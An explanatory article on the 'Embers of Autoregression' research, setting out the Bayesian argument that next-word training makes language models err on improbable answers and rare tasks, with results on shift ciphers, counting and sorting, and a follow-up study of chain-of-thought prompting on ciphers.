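# "Embers of Autoregression": how training on next-word prediction affects what language models get right

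## The argument: predicting a model's errors from its training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of what they know by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. This is called autoregression. An "ember of autoregression" is a pattern that this training leaves in a model's behaviour on some other task, such as sorting a list or decoding a cipher.

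In *Embers of Autoregression*, a preprint from September 2023, R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao, Dan Friedman, Mathew Hardy and Thomas L. Griffiths tried to predict where language models would go wrong from how developers train them. All five were then at Princeton University, and their method came from cognitive science. A revised version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in October 2024. It expanded the tests from two models to five and reworked the theory. The phrase "embers of autoregression" is a response to an earlier paper by other researchers, who had reported "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in OpenAI's GPT-4.

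"Embers of Autoregression" mainly predicts that a model will make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and when Internet text rarely illustrates the task, even if neither affects what the right answer is. As predicted, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

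### Next-word prediction and shift ciphers

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that it uses to turn a piece of text into a probability for every word in a vocabulary. Given "I wrote a", a good model assigns high probability to "letter" or "book" and very little to "waffle". The parameters start out random. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the prediction at each position with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to raise that word's probability in that context. To generate text, the program draws a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. The units are actually tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words.

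The training passages come mostly from the Internet, which contains examples of many different tasks. Somewhere in it, "17 + 34 =" precedes "51" and "In summary" precedes a summary, so a network that learns to predict the next word well also learns some arithmetic and some summarising. That is why people can use one model for so many tasks. It also means that the model is trained on each task only as often as Internet text illustrates it.

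McCoy and his co-authors used shift ciphers as their running example. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The best known is rot-13, short for "rotate by 13", which people on puzzle forums use to post hints that nobody will read by accident. Decoding is deterministic, meaning that a rule fixes the one right answer for each input. The obvious method, moving each letter back by the same number of places, works equally well for a shift of 12 or 13 and for meaningful or meaningless text. Someone who had decoded a rot-13 message by hand could presumably decode a rot-12 message too.

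### The teleological approach

McCoy and his co-authors call their method teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "goal". They identify the problem that shaped a system and use it to predict how the system will behave.

One of the idea's two main sources is the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which a scientist can study anything that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which McCoy and Griffiths co-wrote, applies these levels to AI. Studying a brain takes guesswork at every level, but Ku and colleagues point out that people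 wrote the training objective for language models, so the computational level is the only one where an investigator starts from something well understood.

The other source is the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1990 that a goal, an environment and a set of computational limits together define the problem facing a mind. For a machine learning system, these are the training task, the training text and the architecture. A standard language model therefore has to predict the next word in samples of Internet text using a Transformer, a type of neural network. McCoy and colleagues base their first expectations on these three factors. Neural networks are statistical systems, and the task and text make them sensitive to the statistics of word sequences on the Internet.

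Language models are trained to predict the next word, but people use them for other tasks. "Embers of Autoregression" compares this to an example from biology. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and humans later began walking on two. An upright spine bears strains that a horizontal one does not, which makes people prone to lower back pain. We couldn't explain that pain by considering only what a two-legged body needs. The paper argues that language models should likewise make some errors that come from their training on next-word prediction, and that we couldn't explain by considering only the tasks people give them.

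Teleological explanation has a mixed record in biology, where it is easy to invent a purpose for a trait after the fact. McCoy and colleagues grant that such explanations can mislead and that a model's goals will not explain all of its properties. The method is useful when it leads to a test that nobody would otherwise have run. People who evaluate models usually start from abilities they would like a model to have. Someone testing rot-13 this way would write a few messages and count the correct decodings. They would have no reason to vary how plausible the messages were, because plausibility plays no part in how people think about ciphers.

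### How probability gets into a deterministic task

The formal argument starts by treating the model's job as a search for the most probable continuation. Call the text given to the model the input and its continuation the output. The best output is the one with the highest P(output | input), the probability of that output given that input. Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, rewrites this quantity:

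P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so it doesn't affect which is most probable. That depends only on the product of the other two terms. The prior, P(output), is the probability of the answer before considering the input. The likelihood, P(input | output), is how probable the input would be if that answer were the right one.

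When several answers are possible, the prior rightly affects the choice between them, but in a deterministic task it should have no effect. If the coded word is "pbt" and the cipher is rot-13, the message can only be "cog". Every other word has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, however large its prior.

That reasoning holds only if the likelihoods are exactly right. A network estimates them from examples, and its estimates are very rarely exactly zero, so wrong answers keep a small likelihood, which is multiplied by the prior. If a wrong answer is much more common in text than the right one, it can end up with the higher probability.

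As an invented example, suppose the message is "cog" and the only plausible alternative is "dog", which differs by one letter and is 200 times as common. Suppose also that a model has seen a lot of rot-13 but much less rot-12, in which "cog" becomes "oas", so its likelihood estimates are less noisy for rot-13.

| Cipher and input | Likelihood if the message is "cog" | Likelihood if it is "dog" | Odds from the likelihoods | Odds from the prior | Combined odds |
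|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common: rot-13, "pbt" | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 1,000 to 1 for "cog" | 200 to 1 for "dog" | 5 to 1 for "cog" |
| Rare: rot-12, "oas" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 to 1 for "cog" | 200 to 1 for "dog" | about 2.2 to 1 for "dog" |

Even in the rare cipher, the letters favour the right word by 90 to 1, but the model gets it wrong because the prior favours the rival by 200 to 1. An error occurs whenever the prior favours the rival by more than the likelihoods favour the right word. If the message is "dog" instead, with the same cipher and the same amount of noise, the likelihoods favour "dog" by 90 to 1 and the prior favours it by 200 to 1. The odds on the correct answer are then 18,000 to 1, and the noise causes no error because the right answer is also the common one.

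The same arithmetic predicts that wrong answers should tend to be more probable text than the right ones. When a model can barely do a task, its likelihoods will be nearly the same for every possible answer, so its output should look like a sample from the prior alone.

McCoy and colleagues add in a footnote that they do not assume a network computes a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them. Their analysis is at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem to be solved. They expect the network's behaviour to resemble that of a system that solved the problem this way, whatever its internal mechanism.

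More recent work has found something like a prior inside language models. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) examined the matrix that turns a network's final internal state into word probabilities. In all four model families they studied, a single direction in that matrix encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. Predictions depend strongly on that direction at the start of a passage and less as coherent context builds up. When the researchers spliced a second article into the middle of the first, the dependence rose sharply again. Weakening the direction's influence by about a third in a small Llama model removed 14% of the model's errors on school mathematics problems, while strengthening it made the model worse. In one of those problems, the model had originally produced a comma instead of the word that led to the right count.

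This is good evidence that models fall back on frequency when the context provides little information. The prior is crude, though, because it covers only single tokens, whereas the argument about ciphers depends on a prior over whole sentences. When Liu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment on nine models, all nine improved at their best setting, but only two of the gains were statistically significant.

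### Which effects should be large

The derivation involves three probabilities, and McCoy and colleagues do not expect them to matter equally.

Output probability, meaning how likely the correct answer is as a piece of ordinary text, should affect accuracy on nearly every task. This prior probability influences a model's answer whenever the model is at all uncertain, and neural networks almost always are.

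Task frequency should matter in nearly as many cases. It is how often Internet text illustrates a task, and the journal version calls it task probability. For example, rot-13 is over 100 times as common online as rot-12. A model with few examples of a task will have noisy likelihood estimates for every input in that task, as in the second row of the table. It could avoid this by applying what it learned from the common cipher to the rare one, but generalising from one task to another is harder for neural networks than generalising from one example to another.

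Input probability, meaning how likely the input is to occur in ordinary text, should have a weaker and less consistent effect. A rare input lowers accuracy only if the model needs to have seen that exact input before. This could happen to some extent with ciphers, since a model will have seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". But a network that can do a task can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. The clear exceptions should be questions of pure recall, such as a public figure's date of birth, which nobody can work out from the name.

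The preprint argued separately for an effect of task frequency, on the ground that networks do better with more practice. The journal version derives the effects of both task frequency and input probability from noise in the likelihood. This derivation is tidier, and it explains why the effects of input probability and output probability should differ so much in size.

### What the authors do not claim

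McCoy and colleagues make a claim of the form "for language models, X is harder than Y", and they state that they are not claiming models cannot do X. Showing that a model cannot do X would require trying every way of asking, whereas a comparison only requires asking for X and Y in the same way. They therefore mostly used basic prompting, which means requesting the answer directly without asking the model to reason first.

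The claim is also hard to refute, because the authors count any setting in which the predicted difference appears as support, even if models score perfectly in other settings. This is logically fair, since a test that a model gets entirely right cannot show which half was harder. But a difference that appeared only in contrived conditions would do little to help anyone decide whether to trust a model. Equal accuracy on common and rare tasks, or on likely and unlikely answers, would count against the claim if scores were well short of 100%.

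They also left out instruction tuning, a shorter phase after next-word prediction in which developers teach most models to respond to requests in ways people prefer. Their reason was that next-word prediction is much longer and so, they conjecture, shapes the model more. The length of a phase is a rough guide to its influence. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), later wrote that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone, which by then included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

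Systems trained in other ways could also show the predicted effects. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks. An effect of task frequency is therefore weak evidence about autoregression in particular. An effect of output probability in a deterministic task is better evidence, though it is also consistent with other ways of modelling text.

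### Does "next-word predictor" confuse levels?

In early 2026, people argued over whether calling an AI a next-word predictor means anything. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that next-word training is only the first stage in building a modern chatbot. Some readers replied that the later stages are just layers on top. In February, the blogger Scott Alexander made a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

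Alexander thinks that calling an AI a mere predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. At the level below evolution, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, much as a language model learns by predicting the next token. In both cases, learning produces procedures for getting things right, so if training by prediction makes an AI a mere predictor, it makes humans mere predictors too.

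The premise about brains is less certain than he makes it sound. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls predictive coding one of the most prominent theories of how the brain learns but treats the question as open. He reports that apparent signs of the brain encoding future words may come from the statistical structure of language.

If he is right about brains, people should have embers too, and to some extent they do. Psychologists who study reading use a formula with the same two parts, a prior for what the writer probably meant and a likelihood for how it might have been garbled. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, describe earlier experiments with sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter". When asked who or what received something, readers answered correctly only 50 to 60% of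 the time, compared with nearly 100% for sensible versions. The rest of the time, they had mentally corrected the sentence. But in Bader and Meng's own German experiments, readers seldom did this when an implausible sentence had the usual subject-first order. Readers also have some reason to suspect a writing error, whereas a cipher with a stated shift contains nothing to correct. McCoy and colleagues accept that humans share these sensitivities to some degree. They suspect the effects are milder in humans, because people face many tasks besides predicting words and can use working memory and explicit reasoning, but they ran no matched test on people.

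None of this does much damage to a claim about training pressures. We can say that upright walking hurts because our ancestors walked on four legs without saying that people are quadrupeds. Alexander concludes that humans and AIs may differ in their strengths and weaknesses according to the prediction tasks that trained them, which is close to the premise of "Embers of Autoregression". But his point does show that the paper's argument depends on how the model computes its answer. If training had given a model the exact procedure for undoing a shift, and the model ran it without mistakes, "dog" would get a likelihood of zero and its prior probability would make no difference. The training objective alone does not determine whether a model learns such a procedure, which is a question about the algorithmic level.

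The objection has more force against the closing line of the journal paper, where McCoy and colleagues write that language models *are* "statistical next-word prediction systems". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) offers a test for such claims about what a thing is. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and it remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker never reworked the formula for that purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy, because its makers altered it to be a better one. Language models that developers have further trained to answer questions look more like Play-Doh. By that test, the closing line holds only for a model at the end of its first phase of training, which is the phase McCoy and colleagues chose to analyse. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large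 Language Models"*, regretted a similar ambiguity in his own work, where readers could take some sentences to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor. The predictions about ciphers and lists require only the weaker claim that the first phase of training left a prior whose influence later training did not remove.

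## The first case: five models on eleven simple tasks

McCoy and colleagues first tested their predictions in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the journal version, they added Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. Newer models replaced all five long ago, so the scores in this section don't indicate how well a current model would do. They matter because of the pattern of errors they show.

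### Tasks, sentences and statistics

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that involve unlikely text, such as enciphered messages, so that the models would make enough mistakes to compare. Most of the eleven tasks can be done with a simple procedure that works for any input. These include putting a reversed sentence back in order, counting the words in a list, joining first letters into an acronym and sorting words alphabetically.

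Each prompt stated the rule, gave a short worked example where the task needed one, and asked for the answer. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. Most conditions had 100 items, but the acronym task had 1,000 and the counting task had 30 for each list length. With 100 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Most of the differences below are much larger.

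The sentence tasks used three matched sets of 100 sentences. The high-probability set came from recent articles on Global Voices, an online news service. For the medium-probability set, the researchers had RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks, replace words with others of the same length that were grammatical but unlikely in context. For the low-probability set, they shuffled all the words of each medium-probability sentence except the first and last. One sentence began as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and ended as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

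GPT-4's probabilities for these sentences were not available, so "Embers of Autoregression" used those of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The average log probability of the answers fell from −58 to −86 to −145 across the three sets, where more negative means less likely. For the rot-13 versions of the same sentences, it stayed between −303 and −307. So in the decoding test, the answers differed greatly in probability while the inputs hardly differed. The three sets of answers also had the same average number of letters and tokens.

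Task frequency was harder to measure. McCoy and colleagues counted phrases in C4, a large public collection of web text. For ciphers, they searched for terms such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher" and removed false hits by hand, including mentions of a gene called ROT2. These counts are rough because a page can mention a cipher without showing an example, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how closely C4 resembled GPT-4's training text.

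Finally, "Embers of Autoregression" used logistic regression to check that an apparent effect of answer probability did not come from another factor, such as sentence length. This statistical method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer while holding the others fixed.

### Unlikely answers

GPT-4 did worse on low-probability answers in all five of the tasks below, which the preprint reports in detail.

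| Task | Accuracy, high-probability answers | Accuracy, low-probability answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Restoring the order of a reversed sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms from first letters | 76% | 67% |

The effect was statistically significant for every combination of model and task except two. Gemini 1.0 decoded no shift ciphers, so its accuracy could not fall, and Claude 3 showed no clear effect on acronyms.

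The largest drop in the table, on article swapping, is also the hardest to interpret. The input and output share nearly all their words, so an unlikely output always comes with an unlikely input. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues ran the task in both directions on the high-probability sentences. When GPT-4 had to move articles out of place and produce an ungrammatical sentence, it scored 57% or 5%, depending on which way the articles moved. When it had to undo those same changes and produce a normal sentence, it scored 83% and 62%. The probability of the output clearly mattered, although one kind of scrambling was also harder than the other in both directions.

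A second rot-13 test addresses the possible objection that nobody wants to decode a shuffled sentence. The researchers changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences to a similar-looking word that was grammatical but odd. When decoding "their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". It also replaced "otters" with "others", and "beige" with "big" in "a very beige responsibility". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the expected word more often than the correct one.

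This is better evidence for the theory than the drop in accuracy, because the theory predicted which wrong answers would appear. It also has the clearest practical consequence. Readers can easily spot a garbled decoding, but they have no reason to suspect an error when they see "changed" in a fluent sentence.

Counting showed the same effect with numbers. The models' accuracy often peaked when the list's length was a multiple of ten, and GPT-4 answered 30 when given 29 copies of a letter. Round numbers are common in text, but so are small numbers, which makes the effects of frequency and size hard to separate. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the number's frequency and 0.70 with its size, where 1 is a perfect match. Frequency was the better predictor for every model except Llama 3.

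To separate the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size, McCoy and colleagues picked twelve numbers, such as 45 and 80, that are at least twice as common in web text as the two numbers on either side. They compared accuracy on these numbers with accuracy on their neighbours, which are the same size on average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on the common numbers.

### Rare tasks

The clearest test of task frequency used all 25 possible shift ciphers on the same ordinary sentences. The three most common shifts in C4 are 13, 3 (Julius Caesar's choice) and 1 (the simplest example for a textbook). GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on a shift of 3 and about 50% on a shift of 13, but under 3% on each of the other 22 shifts. The difficulty of counting through the alphabet would not predict a score of 2% on a shift of 2 when GPT-4 did well on shifts of 1 and 3.

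The errors on rare shifts also differed in kind. GPT-4's rot-13 answers were on average about three single-letter changes away from the correct text, while its rot-10 answers were 68 changes away, and many of those were famous sayings. It decoded one message about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. The Bayesian analysis predicts answers like this when a model can barely do the task.

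Some errors on rot-2 need a different explanation. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as a remark about a "decryption" that was "engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is a rarer word than "decision", so its general frequency cannot explain the error. McCoy and colleagues think the prompt's discussion of ciphers made related words more likely. Next-word prediction would encourage this too, since the topic of a passage usually helps predict what comes next. But a prior over answers that ignores the input does not capture this effect.

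Four other tasks also came in a common and a rare version:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding English in a play language | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" | 39% | "Boar Etruscan", which adds "-uv" | 13% |
| Applying a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Forming acronyms | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

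The common function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain worked examples. The researchers invented Boar Etruscan for the experiment. They also compared five variants of Pig Latin whose endings for words starting with a vowel differ by at most one letter. GPT-4's encoding accuracy fell from 42% for the most common variant to 23% for a rare one. Decoding accuracy varied less, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

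Some of the rare versions may be harder than the common ones. People learn the alphabet forwards, and picking out the second letter of a word is arguably more work than picking out the first. For sorting, McCoy and colleagues controlled for this by testing numbers as well as words. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as its reverse, but for numbers, descending order is only about 1.5 times as common as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not hard in itself. The acronym task had no such control, so its result deserves less weight than the one on ciphers.

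It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned to compute the temperature function or memorised many pairs of temperatures. Both GPT models did better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, even for inputs above 500, which seldom appear in such conversions. Either explanation could account for this. The models also did better when the prompt opened with an uninformative sentence about returning an answer based on an input, and the researchers could not explain why.

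Other results fit the theory loosely. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. "Embers of Autoregression" suggests that those shifts appear more often in explanatory text, and that GPT-4's training data may have included more of that text. Claude 3 did well on several rare shifts, which suggests a more general decoding method, although its accuracy still jumped at 13. Llama 3 did slightly better on the common linear function than on the rare one, but not significantly so. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored too close to zero on most shift ciphers to reveal any difference between common and rare shifts, so the cipher evidence comes almost entirely from the other three models.

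### Rare inputs

The probability of the input mattered much less, as the authors had predicted. GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11% when encoding shuffled ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4's scores in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In counting, the effects were mostly tiny, and in two of four comparisons scores were slightly better on the rarer items.

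McCoy and colleagues also used rot-13 to compare the effects of inputs and outputs. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting each letter by 13 places twice returns the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. The two tasks differ only in whether the ordinary English is the input or the output. GPT-4 scored 51% when English was the output and 21% when it was the input.

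Enciphered text complicates the comparison because it breaks into more tokens. The coded sentences averaged about 46 tokens and the plain ones about 20, so a model writing enciphered text has more than twice as many chances to make a mistake. Reversing a sentence gives a fairer comparison, since it is also its own inverse but leaves the number of tokens nearly unchanged. On that task, GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was ordinary English and 86% when the input was, so the asymmetry is smaller but still present.

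Birthdays were the exception, as was also predicted. GPT-4 gave the correct birth date 99% of the time for the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the time for the least frequently mentioned. The four frequency groups shared the same birth dates, so the answers were equally probable. A model without a search tool can only have learned a birthday from its training text, which mentions famous people more often. Every person in the test had a Wikipedia page giving the date, so a system that could look things up would have scored close to 100%.

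The authors suspect that models rely partly on memory even when a task has a rule. GPT-4 encoded ordinary sentences in rot-13 better than unusual ones, which suggests to them that it had partly memorised the rot-13 forms of particular words instead of learning to shift letters.

### A parallel study of altered rules

At about the same time, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They started from a different question, whether models have general skills or procedures tied to familiar conditions. They created "counterfactual tasks" by changing an assumption in tasks that models did well. For example, models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, run Python programs in which list positions start at 1 instead of 0, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

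Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, and all four did substantially worse under the changed rules. In some arithmetic cases, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. A model might have missed the instruction, so they added an easier question to check that it had understood, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task.

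Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results also bear on task frequency. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to the familiar base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are presumably more common in text, but Wu and colleagues did not measure this. McCoy and colleagues measured frequency for several of their tasks, and they regard the counterfactual results as a special case of their own findings. The two sets of tasks do not overlap, which makes the agreement more convincing.

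Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on what the models could do. Scores under the changed rules were mostly above chance, and models that did better on the normal version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. They concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also admitted that it is hard to guarantee that both versions are equally difficult. For example, naming a note of a melody in a new key may take an extra step, because musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it.

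### Objections and replies

Several of the tasks depend on letters, and language models process tokens, so the models may have failed because they lacked information about spelling. To test this, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and both got at least 99.8% right. The test doesn't fully rule this out, since an enciphered word is usually several tokens and isn't a real word. But a general difficulty with letters would hurt likely and unlikely sentences alike, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 decoded the likely ones four times as often.

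The lack of human participants is a more serious gap. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding rot-13 by hand would also turn some "otters" into "others", but that their performance would vary much less from one shift to another. Wu and colleagues similarly suppose that people given enough time could cope with unfamiliar rules. Both guesses are plausible. The experiments measure how far models depart from a rule, but without data from people on the same items, they can't be used to compare models with humans.

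A short computer program can solve most of these tasks, and the authors noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code. They argue that this supports their theory, since one would expect Python to shift letters reliably and a next-word predictor to struggle. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the cipher results matter less in practice for anyone whose model has a code tool.

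Larger models and better prompts also raised the scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every task but showed the same overall pattern, though the gap between common and rare answers sometimes narrowed. On acronyms, that gap was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and 9 for GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues found that giving the models several solved examples did not remove the effects of probability. Wu and colleagues still saw a substantial gap in base-9 addition and most of the other unusual bases after as many as 16 examples. Asking the model to rate a question's difficulty did not help identify errors either. In an informal check, GPT-4 gave a difficulty of 1 out of 10 to each of fifteen questions it had just answered wrongly.

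When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 work through the ciphers letter by letter before answering, it decoded them considerably better. Likely messages were still easier than unlikely ones, and accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. But the difference between rot-13 and rot-2, the pair they had originally chosen, was no longer significant, and they pointed instead to a significant difference between rot-13 and rot-12. A comparison chosen after the original one failed is weak evidence on its own, so the effect of task frequency is less certain than the effect of answer probability when a model writes out its steps.

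## The second case: step-by-step prompting on ciphers

GPT-4's letter-by-letter working is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before giving its answer. A chain of thought might help because the model carries out a procedure, or because the extra text gives it more chances to recall something it has seen. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by studying shift ciphers in much finer detail.

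### The design and the puzzle

This study used single seven-letter strings instead of the whole sentences used in the first. The researchers made each string by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter token, so every answer had the same length and number of tokens. They used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each string was as a word, then sorted the strings into five bins by probability. The bins range from ordinary words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall" at the top to nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx" at the bottom. The researchers enciphered the strings with all 25 shifts and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on them.

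They wrote four prompts:

- The standard prompt described the cipher, gave one solved example and asked for the answer.
- The letter-by-letter prompt also showed the working for the example, one line per letter, and asked the model to do the same.
- The arithmetic prompt numbered the alphabet from 0 to 25. The model had to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift, and turn the result back into a letter.
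- The number prompt left letters out altogether. The model received a sequence of numbers and subtracted the shift from each, wrapping around at 26.

GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts with the standard prompt and averaged 32% when it worked letter by letter. It was almost perfect on the number version, and most of its few failures there were unfinished answers.

The number version is the same task in different symbols, so GPT-4 could clearly do the arithmetic. If it had applied that ability consistently, it would have scored close to 100% on letters too. The letter-by-letter prompt also requires the model to know each letter's position in the alphabet, so comparing it with the number version isn't quite fair. GPT-4 did better with the arithmetic prompt, which supplied those positions, but it still fell short. Simple recall doesn't explain the results well either, because step-by-step prompting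 also helped on shifts with few examples in web text.

### Four signatures

Prabhakar and colleagues considered four processes that could produce the answers. Each predicts a different curve when accuracy is plotted against the shift, *k*.

Symbolic reasoning applies an exact rule, so accuracy should be 100% at every shift and for every string.

Under noisy reasoning, the model follows the rule but can make a mistake in each small operation. Undoing a shift of *k* takes *k* steps backward or 26 − *k* steps forward, so the shorter route has min(*k*, 26 − *k*) steps. The model doesn't write these steps out, since its chain of thought has one line per letter whatever the shift. Suppose each step independently fails 1% of the time. The model then decodes a seven-letter string correctly with probability 0.99 raised to the power 7 × min(*k*, 26 − *k*). This probability is 93% for a shift of 1 or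 25 and falls to its lowest value, 40%, at a shift of 13.

Memorisation predicts the best score at a shift of 13, because that shift is the most common online, while noisy reasoning predicts the worst score there. A shift of 1 is a poor test because it is both common and easy, so both explanations predict a high score.

Probabilistic reasoning gives weight to the prior, as in the Bayesian argument, so common words should beat nonsense strings at the same shift.

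A model can combine these processes, and GPT-4's results showed signs of all but the first. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, except for a spike at 13. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

A logistic regression on GPT-4's answers supported this interpretation. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift in web text and the number of steps by the shorter route all had significant effects, while the probability of the enciphered input did not. With 12,500 answers, even a small effect would be significant, so the shape of the curve is stronger evidence than the p-values. The evidence for memorisation depends heavily on one shift, because the other common shifts are easy.

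Some of the noise came from moving letters in the wrong direction. Undoing a shift of 20 means moving each letter 20 places back or 6 forward, and GPT-4 sometimes moved letters 6 back. For shifts of 20 to 23, the letters it wrote clustered around the correct answer and the answer this mistake would give. Its accuracy on rot-13 fell from 30% at a temperature of 0 to 0.33% at a temperature of 1, so it must have been giving wrong letters a fair amount of probability, whereas an exact rule would give them none.

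### When the answer departs from the chain

Once a model has decoded each letter, it only has to copy the letters out in order. If its steps give S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "staz". A model influenced by the prior probability of words might write "stay" instead. This makes a correct answer wrong if the message was "staz", but corrects the error if the message was "stay" and the model decoded the last letter incorrectly.

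Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 strings in each of four conditions and counted how often its reasoning chains and final answers were right. The percentages below are shares of the right chains or of the wrong chains, not of all 100 strings.

| Shift and type of answer | Right chains | Right chain, wrong answer | Wrong chains | Wrong chain, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable | 26 | 7 (27%) | 74 | 34 (46%) |
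| Rot-4, improbable | 21 | 14 (67%) | 79 | 1 (1%) |
| Rot-13, probable | 16 | 1 (6%) | 84 | 55 (65%) |
| Rot-13, improbable | 16 | 9 (56%) | 84 | 19 (23%) |

The prior helped with probable answers and hurt with improbable ones. In rot-4, GPT-4 gave the right answer after nearly half of its wrong chains when that answer was a common word, but after only one in 79 when it was nonsense. It also gave a wrong answer after two-thirds of the correct chains that spelled nonsense. Some of those failures could be copying errors, since an unfamiliar string is harder to assemble from its letters, but copying errors can't explain how the model reached the right word after a wrong chain.

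In the table, the chains were about equally accurate for probable and improbable strings, at 26 against 21 in rot-4 and 16 each in rot-13. The final answers differed much more, at 53 against 8 in rot-4 and 70 against 26 in rot-13. So at these two shifts, nearly all of the effect of probability arose when GPT-4 combined the letters into a final answer.

The same is true of rot-13's advantage. GPT-4's chains were less accurate for rot-13 than for rot-4, as noisy reasoning predicts, and only its final answers were better. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two paths to a rot-13 answer, one through the chain and one straight from the coded word to a memorised solution. For rot-4 it may have had only the chain. This explanation works well for common words. It is less clear how memory corrected the answers for 19 nonsense strings, which GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen in code, unless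 it had also learned the rot-13 forms of short groups of letters.

Overriding the chain improved accuracy here. Across the 400 strings, 79 chains and 157 final answers were correct. When a chain is this unreliable, it makes sense to treat it as evidence about the answer and combine it with a prior. However, the gain may be limited to these two shifts, because the paper reports that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its chains.

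### What the written letters contribute

A chain of thought could help because the model can use the text it has written, or because writing gives it more time to compute internally. To distinguish between these explanations, Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, they told it to think about the correct letter without writing it down.

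With both versions, accuracy fell back to about what it had been with the standard prompt. Many of the wrong answers were words such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram". Without any decoded letters, GPT-4 seems to have guessed from the topic of the prompt, much as it had when it turned "decision" into "decryption" in the earlier experiments.

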